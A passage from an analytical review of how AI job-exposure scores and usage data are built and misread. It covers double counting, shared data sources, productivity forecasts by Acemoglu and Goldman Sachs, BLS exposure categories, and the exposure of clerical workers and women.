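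Figures based on use can be misread in a similar way. *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026), the full report on Gemini use, gives a figure of 21% of tasks for the median occupation with any recorded use. Axios reported this as "the average worker using it for only 21% of tasks". But an occupation's figure pools everyone's conversations. If ten workers each used AI for a different one of ten tasks, the occupation's figure would be 100%, while the average worker would have used AI for 10% of the tasks.

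Iscenko and colleagues make a related mistake themselves by treating a share of conversations as a share of people. About 14% of conversations in Google's two consumer products concern work, and they apply this share to the products' monthly users to estimate that 135 to 260 million people use AI for work. But if every user devoted 14% of their conversations to work, all of them would be using AI for work. The range is wide presumably because many people use both products, and adding the two user bases would count them twice. Allowing for this overlap is sensible, but it doesn't correct for the difference between conversations and people.

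### One conversation, several occupations

Many occupations involve nearly the same activities, so a single conversation can match tasks in several of them. Suppose people have 900 conversations about checking invoices, and three occupations list a similar task. Crediting each occupation with all 900 brings the total to 2,700. Crediting each with 300 keeps the total at 900, but the equal split is a guess, since bookkeepers may have started 800 of the conversations.

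Studies of usage logs handle double counting in different ways. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method for Anthropic's first report on Claude use.

| Study | What a conversation is matched to | How occupations get credit |
|---|---|---|
| Handa and colleagues (Claude) | One task | Equal shares for all occupations that list the task |
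| *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (public ChatGPT conversations) | Up to three tasks | In proportion to how many of the matched tasks belong to each occupation |
| Tomlinson and colleagues (Copilot) | About three activities for the user's goal and six for what the AI did | Conversations split equally between activities, but a common activity raises the score of every occupation that includes it |
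| Iscenko and colleagues (Gemini) | A cluster of similar conversations | The cluster goes to an occupation first, then to a task within it |

OpenAI's study of ChatGPT avoids the problem by reporting activities and not assigning them to occupations at all.

In the open-source index, 668,380 conversations produced about 1.67 million matches with tasks, an average of 2.5 per conversation. Simply adding up the matches would have made use look 2.5 times as high as it was.

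Handa and colleagues' rule also preserves the total, but it covers few tasks, because only about 2% of distinct O\*NET task statements appear under more than one occupation. Far more tasks are near-copies with slightly different wording. The classifier has to pick one of these, and that one gets all the credit. When the researchers checked 150 conversations by hand, they judged 86% of the assigned tasks "acceptable". That is reassuring about gross errors, but it doesn't show that the right occupation got the credit if several near-copies would have been acceptable. They also found similar results when they allowed up to three tasks per conversation, so the broad picture probably doesn't depend on the rule, but I would not assume the same for neighbouring occupations with near-identical task lists.

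The Copilot score makes no such division between occupations, because Tomlinson and colleagues want to know where AI is applicable, and an AI system that can gather information for one job can probably do it for another. An activity that makes up at least 0.05% of use counts for every occupation that includes it, adjusted for its importance there and for how well Copilot handles it. This is a problem only if someone adds up the scores to estimate how much people use Copilot, rather than comparing occupations, because the same conversations would be counted once for each occupation.

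### Groups that share members

Suppose that an estimate finds 100 exposed workers, of whom 60 are women, 45 have clerical jobs and 35 are over 55. The three figures add up to 140 because a 58-year-old female secretary appears in all of them. If 40 of the clerical workers are women, the number who are women, clerical workers or both is

60 + 45 − 40 = 65

Adding the older workers to the total requires knowing how many of them are already in either of the other two groups. Without that number, the total could be anything from 65 to 100.

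Overlaps between groups are harder to notice when their shares add up to less than 100%. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* reports that the workforce in a set of occupations with high exposure and relatively good working conditions is 56.1% women, 10.9% Black, 7.7% Asian and 13.5% Hispanic. These groups overlap because women belong to every racial and ethnic group, and the study warns that race and Hispanic ethnicity overlap too. Subtracting the 88.2% total from 100% therefore does not give the share of white men.

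People can also be counted more than once when a report describes groups without giving totals. Anthropic reports that workers in the most exposed occupations are more likely to be older, female, more educated and higher-paid. These groups overlap, so a separate programme for each would reach many of the same people, up to four times each.

Counts of automation and augmentation can also overlap, depending on what the researcher counts. Handa and colleagues gave each conversation one label, so their 43% automation and 57% augmentation add up to 100%. But most occupations had some of both. If an economy had ten occupations with 100,000 workers each, and AI automated some tasks in eight of them and augmented some in nine, 800,000 jobs would be "affected by automation" and 900,000 "affected by augmentation", with at least 700,000 jobs in both groups. To avoid counting jobs twice, researchers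 must either count tasks or put each occupation in only one category, as the ILO did in 2023.

*Where can AI be used?* shows how to correct for a category that belongs in two places. The paper sorts 13,275 AI applications by activity and places 92% under thinking and 32% under interacting. It lists transferring information, which has 22% of the applications, under both headings but counts it only once in the total.

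### One source that looks like several

Observed exposure counts a task only if it was rated feasible in 2023, so the measure is bound to agree with those ratings to some extent. If 50 of 100 tasks are rated feasible, and people use Claude for ten of those and ten of the others, the ratings are useless for predicting use. But observed exposure leaves out the ten used tasks that were not rated feasible, so the ratings appear to cover every task people use AI for.

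The real data allow a rough estimate of how much agreement the filter creates. Mouchel and colleagues calculated how often the 2023 ratings rank a task with recorded use above one without, counting ties as half. The result was 0.766, where 0.5 is chance. Their test set had 3,391 tasks, of which the ratings called 1,863 feasible, and 257 of those had recorded use. That leaves 3,134 tasks without recorded use, 1,528 of them rated infeasible and 1,606 feasible. If the ratings carried no information about use among feasible tasks, the filter alone would give

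(1,528 + ½ × 1,606) / 3,134 = 0.744

Almost all of the apparent success is therefore built in. Among the feasible tasks alone, the ratings scored 0.543, barely better than chance.

The ratings do separate the tasks people bring to Claude from those they don't. Before any filtering, 97% of Claude use fell in tasks rated feasible, according to Anthropic, although these make up only about 55% of all tasks. The filter removes the other 3% of use, which is where one would look for tasks that the 2023 raters wrongly ruled out. Comparing the ratings with unfiltered use avoids this problem.

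Two scores can also share a source without one being part of the other. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* reports a correlation of 0.833 between GPT-4's 2023 ratings and Felten and colleagues' index, and notes that both rely on O\*NET. If O\*NET describes an occupation badly, both scores can be wrong in the same direction.

This limits composite rankings, because averaging several scores, like averaging several language models' ratings, does not remove the errors they share. If *k* scores have equally large errors and the errors have a correlation of ρ with one another, the average is only as precise as this number of independent scores:

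effective number of scores = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

BLS combines five scores to make its exposure categories. If the errors in five scores had a correlation of 0.6, a figure invented for illustration, averaging them would reduce error only about as much as averaging 1.5 independent scores. Nobody knows the true correlation, because the errors can't be observed. But a composite should at least treat scores built on the same task labels as one source and split a single share of the weight among them.

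Reports that cite one another cause the same problem on a larger scale. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Exposure Scores*, traced where the 2023 ratings have gone since publication. (They work at Cohere Labs, part of a company that sells AI models.) One of their chains runs as follows:

1. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues publish the ratings in 2023.
2. Two studies in 2026 build on them. Manning, Aguirre and colleagues combine exposure with workers' capacity to adapt to losing a job, and Massenkoff and McCrory use the ratings in observed exposure.
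3. Heck, Muro and colleagues, in a 2026 Brookings report on career pathways, cite both of these studies but not the original ratings.

The Brookings report takes its exposure figures from two recent sources, a policy study of adaptation by Manning and colleagues and an AI company's study by Massenkoff and McCrory. Both contain the same labels from 2023. The authors overlap too. Sam Manning worked on the original ratings and the adaptation study, while Mark Muro and Shriya Methkupally worked on the adaptation study and the Brookings report. Researchers can properly build on their own work, but here the result is one set of ratings with no independent check. The link to Massenkoff and McCrory is slightly uncertain, because they published in March and Lund and colleagues date the Brookings report to February 2026. Even without that link, the report relies on the 2023 labels through the adaptation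 study.

To avoid double counting, a reader can trace each exposure figure to its original data and count datasets instead of publications. Studies that share the ratings can still provide separate evidence on other questions. Humlum and Vestergaard used the 2023 ratings to choose which Danish occupations to study, as Lund and colleagues note, but their findings on earnings and hours come from Danish records. American payroll data are separate from those records, so the two countries' employment results count as two results. The studies do share the choice of which occupations to call exposed, and repeating the analysis with a score that does not use the 2023 labels would show how much the results depend on that choice.

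## From an exposure score to a forecast

In 2023, economists at Goldman Sachs estimated that AI could automate a quarter of US work, and that this could raise productivity by about 16% over ten years. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, started from a similar share, about a fifth, and forecast a gain of less than 1%. Nearly all of the gap between the two forecasts comes from later steps in the calculation, which exposure scores leave out.

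### The steps after exposure

An exposed task saves labour only if AI costs less than the worker's time, the employer adopts it, and the work then goes faster. As a formula,

labour saved = share exposed × share worth automating × share adopted × saving per task

Suppose AI could speed up 40% of the work in an industry and is cheap enough to use for half of that work. If the employers responsible for 60% of that half adopt AI, and it halves the time the work takes, the industry saves 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 6% of its labour. The saving is proportional to each of the four numbers, so a given percentage error in adoption changes the forecast as much as the same percentage error in exposure.

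Whether the industry then cuts jobs depends on its customers. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, imagines a firm whose ten workers each make one calculator a day until they become ten times as productive. If customers want no more calculators than before, nine of the ten lose their jobs. If lower prices attract enough new buyers, the firm hires. Where firms pass all their savings on to customers,

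jobs after / jobs before = (productivity after / productivity before)^(ε − 1)

Here ε is the elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. A 20% rise in productivity cuts employment by about 9% if ε is 0.5, leaves it unchanged if ε is 1, and raises it by 20% if ε is 2.

AI may also create work that today's task lists don't include. The Goldman Sachs forecast, *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth* (Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues, 2023), cites an estimate that 60% of US workers are in occupations that did not exist in 1940. It also cites evidence that since the 1980s technology has displaced workers faster than it has created new work for them.

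### Acemoglu's calculation

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, forecasts total factor productivity, which is how much the economy produces from a given amount of labour and equipment. The formula is a version of Hulten's theorem, a standard result in growth accounting:

productivity gain = share of tasks that AI affects × average cost saving on those tasks

Acemoglu takes the exposed share, 19.9%, from the 2023 ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, and assumes that firms will find it profitable to use AI for 23% of that work within ten years. That leaves 4.6% of tasks. For the saving, Acemoglu averages two studies of people working with language models, one on professional writing and one on customer support, and gets 27% of labour costs. Labour makes up a little over half of all costs, so the overall saving on an affected task is about 14.4%. The result is

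0.199 × 0.23 × 0.144 = 0.0066

or 0.66% over ten years. Acemoglu then lowers this to 0.53%, because both studies covered tasks that are easy to learn, and AI will probably save less on harder ones.

*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay, objects that Acemoglu's paper claims to cover all of AI's effects on the economy but leaves out the most important channels. This criticism of the paper's scope seems right, because its formula has no term for new products or faster scientific research. The formula can only estimate what AI saves on work people already do.

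Other forecasters have put different numbers into the same formula. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* defines a job as exposed if AI could automate at least half of its activities. The choice of cut-off, which can greatly change the number of workers counted as exposed, can therefore affect growth forecasts too.

### The Goldman Sachs forecast

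Hatzius and colleagues judged 13 of O\*NET's 39 general work activities to be exposed, among them processing information and scheduling. O\*NET rates the difficulty of each activity from 1 to 7, and they assumed that AI could manage anything up to level 4, such as completing tax forms for a small business. They excluded occupations that involve a lot of outdoor or physical work. On these assumptions, they estimated that 25% of US work is exposed, with a range of roughly 15% to 35% under other assumptions.

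They then sorted workers by how much of their job was exposed. They assumed that AI would replace the 7% of workers whose jobs were at least half exposed, a cut-off they chose "for illustration", and that most of these people would find slightly less productive work. Another 63% were in jobs between 10% and 49% exposed and would become more productive. They took the size of that gain from studies of firms that had adopted earlier kinds of AI, where productivity generally grew 2 to 3 percentage points a year faster.

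Most of the forecast depends on this borrowed gain. If AI displaced nobody, Hatzius and colleagues would still expect productivity growth to rise by 1.2 percentage points a year, compared with 1.5 in their main forecast. Exposure affects how many workers get the gain but not how large it is.

| Step | Acemoglu | Hatzius and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work exposed | 20% | 25% |
| Discount for work where AI isn't worth the cost | Only 23% of exposed work counts | None |
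| Gain | 27% of labour costs on affected tasks | About 2 to 3 points a year for partly exposed workers, plus the effect of displacing 7% |
| Start of the ten years | The present | When about half of businesses have adopted generative AI |
| Productivity gain after ten years | 0.66% | About 16% (1.5 points a year) |

Putting the Goldman Sachs exposure figure into Acemoglu's formula raises the result only from 0.66% to 0.83%. Also removing the discount for cost raises it to 3.6%. The larger gain per worker accounts for the remaining factor of about 4.5. Some of that is a difference in accounting, because Hatzius and colleagues forecast output per hour of labour, which also rises when firms buy more equipment for each worker.

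I find Acemoglu's estimate of the gain easier to defend, because it comes from people using language models. The firms in the Goldman Sachs sources had chosen to adopt AI early, and they may have been improving faster than others anyway.

The forecast also depends on how quickly the gains arrive. Hatzius and colleagues calculate that the annual boost would halve if they took 20 years instead of ten. In the later *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027*, Goldman Sachs again put the automatable share at around 25% in advanced economies, but forecast a boost to US growth of only 0.4 points by 2034. The two growth forecasts are compatible because the earlier one describes the decade after widespread adoption, whenever that comes. Whether that decade has begun depends on the survey used. The Census Bureau's adoption rate for firms is still well below half, while the rate in Allen's survey of executives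 is well above it.

### What cheaper AI changes

The 23% is probably the most outdated of Acemoglu's inputs. It comes from a 2024 study of computer vision by Svanberg and colleagues. In that field, a firm often had to pay for a custom system and could recover the cost only if it replaced enough labour. A language model needs much less custom work, and the price of running a model of a given ability has fallen steeply since the study. The share worth automating is now likely to be well above 23% for office tasks.

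But lower prices alone can't raise Acemoglu's forecast to the Goldman Sachs one. If AI became worth using for every exposed task, the result would be 0.199 × 0.144, or 2.9%. To exceed that, AI has to save more than 27% of the labour in each task. If it did all the labour at almost no cost, the same formula would give nearly 11%. That figure is rough, because Hulten's theorem is an approximation for small changes, but it shows how much the forecast can change while exposure stays at 19.9%.

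The price of the model is also only part of what a firm pays. Suppose an insurer pays a clerk $10 to process each claim form. Using AI would cost $12 per form: $3 in model fees, $5 for connecting the model to the insurer's records and $4 for checking the output. The insurer therefore keeps the clerk. If the model fees fall to 10 cents, the total drops to $9.10 and AI becomes worthwhile. But if a regulator requires a full human review that costs $10 by itself, AI would not save money even if the model were free.

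Forecasts for physical work depend on this step even more. Robots can already do most physical tasks, by Anthropic's estimate, but are rarely cheap enough to compete with people.

### When tasks depend on one another

An average exposure score treats tasks as independent. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models a job in which the qualities of the tasks are multiplied together, so one badly done task spoils the whole output. The name refers to the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In their model, automating some tasks gives the worker more time for the rest.

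Suppose a worker divides a 40-hour week equally among five tasks and does each at a quality of 1. Output is the product of the five qualities, so it is also 1. If AI takes over three tasks at the same quality, the worker can spend 20 hours instead of eight on each of the other two. This raises their quality to 2.5 and output to 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25. Output can still rise if AI is worse than the worker. It is 0.6³ × 6.25 = 1.35 if AI's quality is 0.6, but only 0.78 if AI's quality is 0.5. The job is 60% exposed in all of these cases, because AI does three of its five tasks.

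Gans and Goldfarb conclude that indices which add up task scores will overstate displacement when tasks depend on one another. The direction of that error is plausible, but the effect in my example is implausibly large because the example assumes that quality rises in proportion to time. A lawyer who spends 20 hours on a contract instead of eight rarely makes it two and a half times as good.

The protection also disappears once AI can do every task. A reader of Imas's post points out that workers in such jobs would become more and more valuable, then suddenly stop being valuable.

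Imas argues that average exposure can also understate the risk. If automating a task costs a firm $10 million, the investment pays off much better when it removes the last task in a job than when 19 others remain. On this view, a long-haul truck driver may be at greater risk than a management consultant, because the driver spends most of the day on one task, driving, while the consultant does many different things. This is despite the driver's low exposure to language models and the consultant's high exposure. However, the driver's risk comes from self-driving vehicles, which most current exposure scores were not designed to cover.

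The strongest evidence for linked tasks comes from earlier technology. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) compared the tasks of US occupations in 1977 and 2018. Computers took over routine tasks from both accounting clerks and inventory clerks, so an exposure score would have predicted similar outcomes for the two occupations.

| | Employment, 1980 | Employment, 2018 | Real hourly pay, 1980 | Real hourly pay, 2018 |
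|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Autor and Thompson attribute the difference to which tasks remained. Accounting clerks lost mostly simple bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving, so fewer people were qualified for the job and pay rose. Inventory clerks lost their more skilled tasks and kept counting and stocking, which almost anyone could do, so more people entered the occupation and pay fell. Across 303 occupations, removing the less expert tasks predicted higher wages and lower employment, and removing the more expert tasks predicted the opposite.

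The number of accounting clerks may have fallen because qualified people were scarce, but Autor and Thompson acknowledge that firms may instead have needed fewer clerks once each could do more. Their model rules out the second explanation by assuming that demand is elastic (ε above 1). That assumption seems doubtful for bookkeeping, since a firm has only so many accounts to keep. The wage results are therefore more convincing than the explanation for the fall in employment.

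The order of tasks can matter too. Suppose a job has six steps of 20 minutes each, and AI can do three of them almost instantly. Each handover to AI takes the worker 25 minutes of instructing it and checking the result. If the three steps follow one another, one handover covers them all and saves 35 minutes. If they alternate with steps only a person can do, the worker needs three handovers, which take 75 minutes to save 60, and so has no reason to use AI. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) find in their data that workers use AI less in jobs where the exposed steps are scattered, and that AI is more likely to do a step if it also does the steps next to it.

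Exposure indices have barely begun to include such links. Gao and Huang score a task by its weakest step, so a task with four steps that AI can do and one it can't gets 0 instead of the average, 0.8. But they then combine the task scores into an occupation score with a weighted sum, which ignores any dependence between tasks.

### What the Bureau of Labor Statistics published

On 27 August 2026, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) published AI exposure categories alongside its job projections for 2025–35. BLS calculated two numbers for each of 831 occupations. The first is the occupation's median rank across three theoretical sources: Felten and colleagues' index, the 2023 ratings, and a version of those ratings that Eisfeldt and colleagues made with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The second is its median rank across two usage sources, Anthropic's observed exposure and Microsoft's Copilot score. A clustering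 algorithm then grouped occupations with similar pairs of numbers into low, moderate, high and very high exposure.

Two of the three theoretical sources use the same rubric. When they rank an occupation similarly, the median stays close to both ranks, regardless of the occupation's rank in Felten and colleagues' index. The theoretical sources cover AI only up to mid-2023. BLS estimated missing ranks for 75 occupations.

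The BLS exposure categories only compare occupations with one another, and they don't separate automation from augmentation. "An exposure category is not a forecast of employment growth or decline," BLS writes, and it gives the same warning about wages, productivity, the probability of adoption and the replacement of workers. BLS also acknowledges that all five sources ignore bottlenecks and other links between tasks.

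Employment projections can differ widely within the same exposure category. TechInformed reports 206 occupations in the very high category, including customer service representatives and web developers. BLS projects that employment of customer service representatives will fall by 5%, or 141,800 jobs, by 2035, while that of web developers will grow by nearly 4%. BLS expects computers to handle more conversations with customers, and it expects growing demand for digital tools and AI systems to support employment in computer occupations in general.

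In *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections*, Machovec, Rieley and Rolen (2025) of BLS write that AI is well suited to many of a software developer's tasks, but that higher productivity may make software cheaper and so increase demand for it. They saw no clear evidence that the productivity gains would outweigh that demand, and projected that employment of developers would grow 17.9% from 2023 to 2033. In effect, they assumed that demand for software is elastic.

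Exposure scores play a small part in the projections. Slides from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) show that staff used Felten and colleagues' index, and later the 2023 ratings, to choose which occupations to research for effects of AI. They then adjusted the projections conservatively. This is a sensible use of a ranking, but it makes the projections an even weaker test of the scores, because the scores helped determine which occupations BLS researched.

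The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) also assumes that technology advances at its historical pace and that the economy is at full employment in 2035. If AI raised productivity equally in every industry, projected output would rise and projected employment would stay the same. BLS has no data on how the gains will differ between industries, so it leaves them out. It warns that its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if technology advances much faster than before.

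BLS's caution has worked well in some cases and badly in others. Machovec and colleagues report that BLS made no adjustment for self-driving trucks in the 2010s, and employment of heavy truck drivers grew from about 1.7 million in 2012 to over 2.2 million in 2023. BLS did allow for digital cameras when it projected that employment of photograph processing workers would fall 23.6% from 2004 to 2014, but it fell 67%.

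Customer service could be another case where the projection is too cautious. The Daily Herald reports that the occupation lost 130,180 jobs, or 4.8% of its total, between May 2024 and May 2025, almost as many as BLS projects it will lose over the following decade. That year may have been unusual, but for the projection to be right, the decline would have to slow to about a tenth of that pace.

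## What the estimates say about clerical workers and women

Estimates based on different kinds of evidence differ more for clerical work than for almost any other type of work. Raters put it near the top of the exposure rankings, but few clerical workers say in surveys that they use AI. The difference matters most for women, who hold most secretarial and reception jobs.

### High ratings and low use

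The same 2023 ratings have produced two very different figures for office work. Anthropic interpreted them to mean that a language model could speed up 90% of the tasks in office and administrative occupations, according to TechInformed. In *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, Manning and Aguirre (2026) calculated an average exposure of 52.5% from those ratings, still the highest of any major occupation group.

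The main reason for the gap is the tool weight. Anthropic counts a tool-dependent task as fully feasible, while Manning and Aguirre give it half credit. If the two figures covered the same tasks with the same weights, then

direct + tool-dependent = 0.90

direct + ½ × tool-dependent = 0.525

which gives a tool-dependent share of 75% and a direct share of only 15%. The split is rough because the two studies don't weight tasks identically. But it suggests that office work owes most of its high exposure to software that somebody has to connect to the employer's records, phone lines or booking system.

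That would help explain why so few clerical workers use AI. The table compares the adoption rates Bick and colleagues measured in their worker survey with those they predicted from the 2023 ratings, with full credit for tools.

| Occupation | Workers who use generative AI | Predicted rate |
|---|---|---|
| Receptionists and information clerks | 7.6% | 54.0% |
| Medical secretaries and administrative assistants | 16.8% | 61.0% |
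| Bank tellers | 18.1% | 51.8% |
| Data entry keyers | 26.7% | 56.1% |
| Customer service representatives | 30.1% | 61.0% |
| Insurance claims and policy processing clerks | 34.4% | 61.0% |

Three of these occupations have a predicted rate of 61.0%, the same as operations research analysts, who build mathematical models. Presumably all four have the maximum score, which means raters judged that AI with the right tools could speed up every task on their lists, so the score can't distinguish a medical secretary from an operations research analyst.

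Bick and colleagues suggest two kinds of barrier to AI use among clerical workers. The workers may have limited technical skills or little incentive to try AI, and their work often follows a fixed procedure, has to meet compliance rules or involves confidential data. The tasks with lower adoption than predicted fit the second kind. Only 8% of the workers who check materials or documents for accuracy or compliance use AI for it, against a predicted 28%. For operating office equipment, the figures are 4% and 18%. Bick and colleagues think clerical workers could benefit more than most if their employers trained and encouraged them to use AI.

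AI could still threaten clerical jobs even if few clerical workers use it. The survey asks people whether they use AI in their own work. If a clinic installs an automated booking line and employs one receptionist instead of three, the remaining receptionist may truthfully answer no, and the survey no longer counts the other two as receptionists. Yin and Ogut make the same point about usage logs, which are better at capturing help for people who use AI than the replacement of people who don't. I therefore read the 7.6% as evidence that few receptionists get help from AI, but as very weak evidence about whether AI threatens their jobs.

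In the usage logs, the rank of clerical occupations depends on the weighting. When Yin and Ogut reweighted Anthropic's observed exposure to match the workforce, office clerks rose 132 places and customer service representatives rose 145, but the score of office and administrative occupations as a group fell. The group also includes many small occupations, such as statistical assistants, that fell a long way, and an average that counts every occupation equally can fall even when the largest ones rise. The sizes of these jumps are as doubtful as the high rank that the same method gave cashiers.

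### Shares of occupations and shares of jobs

The ILO's March 2026 research brief, *Gen AI, occupational segregation and gender equality in the world of work*, reports that 29% of female-dominated occupations are exposed to generative AI, compared with 16% of male-dominated ones. The shares in the highest exposure categories are 16% and 3%, respectively.

These are shares of occupations, but some accounts present them as shares of jobs. A summary on the website DevelopmentAid, credited to the ILO itself, refers to "29% of women's jobs at risk compared to 16% of men's". Manila Bulletin (2026) similarly reports that 29% of "female-dominated jobs" face exposure.

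The percentages are based on few occupations. According to People Matters, the ILO analysed 436 occupations, of which 82 are female-dominated, 89 are male-dominated and the rest are mixed. So the 29% of female-dominated occupations is about 24 occupations, and the 16% of male-dominated ones is about 14. The highest categories include about 13 female-dominated occupations and 3 male-dominated ones. The comparison leaves out everyone who works in a mixed occupation, and it counts an occupation with a few thousand workers as much as one with millions.

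Suppose a country has ten female-dominated occupations. Three are exposed and employ 50,000 women each, while the other seven employ 350,000 each. Then 30% of the occupations are exposed, but only about 6% of the women work in exposed ones. If the three exposed occupations were the largest, that share could be well above 30%.

The ILO also publishes shares of employment. In its 2025 index, 9.6% of women's jobs in high-income countries were in the top exposure category (UN News, 2025). In the 2026 brief, more than 40% of women's employment is exposed in several countries, including Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the Philippines. The ILO's news release puts the share of all jobs exposed in high-income countries at 41%, whereas the 2025 study put it at 34%, so it is best not to mix figures from the two publications.

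The broad finding that women are more exposed than men doesn't depend on the confusion between occupations and jobs. The ILO finds this pattern in 88% of the countries it analysed. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) finds it in most of 138 countries, and the largest exceptions are countries where many women work in agriculture. Women are more exposed mainly because they are more likely to be secretaries, receptionists and payroll clerks, while men are more likely to work in construction, manufacturing and manual trades.

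Women are also less likely to get the new jobs that AI creates, and exposure scores leave those jobs out. The ILO estimates that women made up about 30% of the world's AI workforce in 2022, up only four percentage points since 2016. In the United States, women made up 26% of hires into AI occupations in 2025, according to LinkedIn research cited in *Women's jobs show greater vulnerability to AI than men's* (Adkins, 2026).

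An occupational score gives men and women in the same job the same exposure, so it can't show whether they use AI equally. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) finds that women's adoption of generative AI in European workplaces was 4.3 percentage points lower than men's after adjusting for demographics. The gap widened after also adjusting for education and experience, because women's qualifications would have predicted higher adoption. It was concentrated among the most exposed workers and remained between men and women in the same broad occupation.

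That gap may already be closing. The European study cites later research that found much smaller differences by late 2025, which would fit a delay in women's adoption better than a lasting divide. *The Gender Gap in AI* (Park, 2026), a Pew Research Center report, finds that similar shares of men and women in the United States now use chatbots, although men use them more often.

### Who could cope with losing a job

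Two people with equally exposed jobs can face very different consequences if they lose them. To capture this, Manning and Aguirre built an index of adaptive capacity for 356 US occupations, which cover about 96% of the workforce. It has four components:

- Savings: the median worker's net liquid wealth, which excludes homes, businesses and vehicles and subtracts unsecured debt.
- Skills: how closely the occupation's skills and activities resemble those of other occupations, with more weight on occupations that are large or growing.
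- Location: how densely jobs are packed into the areas where the occupation's workers live.
- Age: the share of workers aged 55 or over, which lowers the score.

Manning and Aguirre standardise each component, so that 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it, and then take a simple average:

average = (savings + skills + location − share aged 55 or over) / 4

Last, they convert the average to a percentile. Secretaries and administrative assistants outside legal, medical and executive offices are at the 14th percentile, so only about 14% of US workers have lower adaptive capacity. Marketing managers are at the top.

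Manning and Aguirre then combine the index with the 2023 beta scores. The most exposed quarter of the workforce has 37.1 million workers, and 26.5 million of them are in occupations with above-median capacity. Another 6.1 million, or 4.2% of the workforce, are in occupations in the bottom quarter for capacity. About 86% of this last group, or roughly 5.2 million workers, are women, according to Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) in *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, a Brookings report on the same research.

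Both of these January 2026 publications give the figure of 6.1 million, but another version of the analysis gives 3.3 million. Differences this large arise easily because the group contains only ten occupations.

| Occupation | Workers | Exposure | Adaptive capacity (percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office clerks, general | 2.5 million | 50% | 22 |
| Secretaries and administrative assistants (general) | 1.7 million | 59% | 14 |
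| Medical secretaries and administrative assistants | 831,000 | 62% | 23 |
| Insurance sales agents | 469,000 | 53% | 24 |
| Six smaller occupations | about 600,000 | 50% to 62% | 3 to 18 |

If a slightly different method moved office clerks from the 22nd percentile to the 26th, they would leave the bottom quarter and the total would drop to 3.6 million. If the cut-off were the 30th percentile instead of the 25th, receptionists and three smaller occupations would join and the total would rise to 7.4 million. Headcounts of exposed workers have the same problem, but here an occupation has to pass two cut-offs.

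The finding that exposed workers with low capacity to adapt are mostly clerical is more reliable than the estimate of how many of them there are. It held when Manning and Aguirre tried other measures of skills and age and other ways of combining the four components of capacity, which they had weighted equally for simplicity. The Brookings report warns that results for individual occupations are more sensitive to such choices.

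The skills component may make clerical workers look more adaptable than they are. A secretary's skills transfer easily to other office jobs, but AI could reduce many of those jobs at the same time. The index multiplies each possible destination by 1 plus its projected growth, so an occupation expected to shrink by 4% still counts at 96% of its size. Manning and colleagues acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from local job losses in which related occupations remained stable. If AI affected a whole group of related occupations, the number of openings might matter more than any characteristic of the workers.

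The index also gives everyone in an occupation the same capacity, although two office clerks, for example, may differ in their savings and choice of local employers. Across 927 metropolitan and smaller urban areas, the share of workers in these exposed, low-capacity occupations ranges only from 2.4% to 6.9%. It is highest in college towns and state capitals, where universities and government offices employ many administrative staff, and low in technology centres such as San Jose (2.9%).

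### Well-paid professionals or low-paid clerks

Anthropic finds that workers in the most exposed occupations tend to be better educated and better paid than other workers, while the ILO finds that clerical workers are the most exposed. Both findings can be accurate.

An average over all highly exposed workers mostly describes professionals, because there are more of them. In Manning and Aguirre's data, managerial and professional occupations employ 56.9 million people, compared with 17.8 million in administrative support. Managers and professionals have lower average exposure (40% against 52.5%), but many of them are in the most exposed quarter of workers. About 71% of that quarter work in occupations with above-median adaptive capacity. Of the four components of adaptive capacity, savings correlate most strongly with exposure (0.59). The 6.1 million workers don't fit this pattern because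 Manning and Aguirre selected them partly for their low savings.

The comparison group matters too. People in jobs with hardly any recorded AI use, such as cooks and bartenders, are often paid less than office workers. A secretary can therefore earn more than the typical unexposed worker but much less than the typical exposed one.

*When AI Enters the Workplace, Who Faces Greater Risks?* (Cerquitelli, 2026) finds that exposure in male-dominated occupations is concentrated in skilled, well-paid work, while in female-dominated occupations it is about equally high at every level of skill and pay. The familiar finding that exposure rises with pay may therefore largely reflect men's jobs. Men in low-paid jobs probably do manual work that a language model can't do, whereas women in low-paid jobs may well work at a desk.

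Which occupations rank as most exposed also depends on the definition of exposure and the technology being measured. Under the ILO's standard, which is stricter than the 2023 rubric's, data entry and bookkeeping rank above most professional work. Cerquitelli finds that exposure to language models is higher in female-dominated occupations, but exposure to AI more broadly is higher in male-dominated ones. The claim that women are more exposed is therefore better supported for language models than for AI in general.

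### Age and race

In Anthropic's data, the most exposed workers are older than average, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment fell among the youngest. These results are compatible because the first describes the age of the people who hold the jobs, while the second describes the change in how many young people get them. An occupation that hires fewer beginners will also have an older workforce after a few years, so a high average age can result from decline.

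Across Manning and Aguirre's occupations, the share of workers aged 55 or over is only weakly correlated with exposure (0.15). Age matters more for finding work after a job loss. Manning and Aguirre cite a study by Farber, which found that US workers aged 55 to 64 who had lost a job were about 16 percentage points less likely to be re-employed than those aged 35 to 44.

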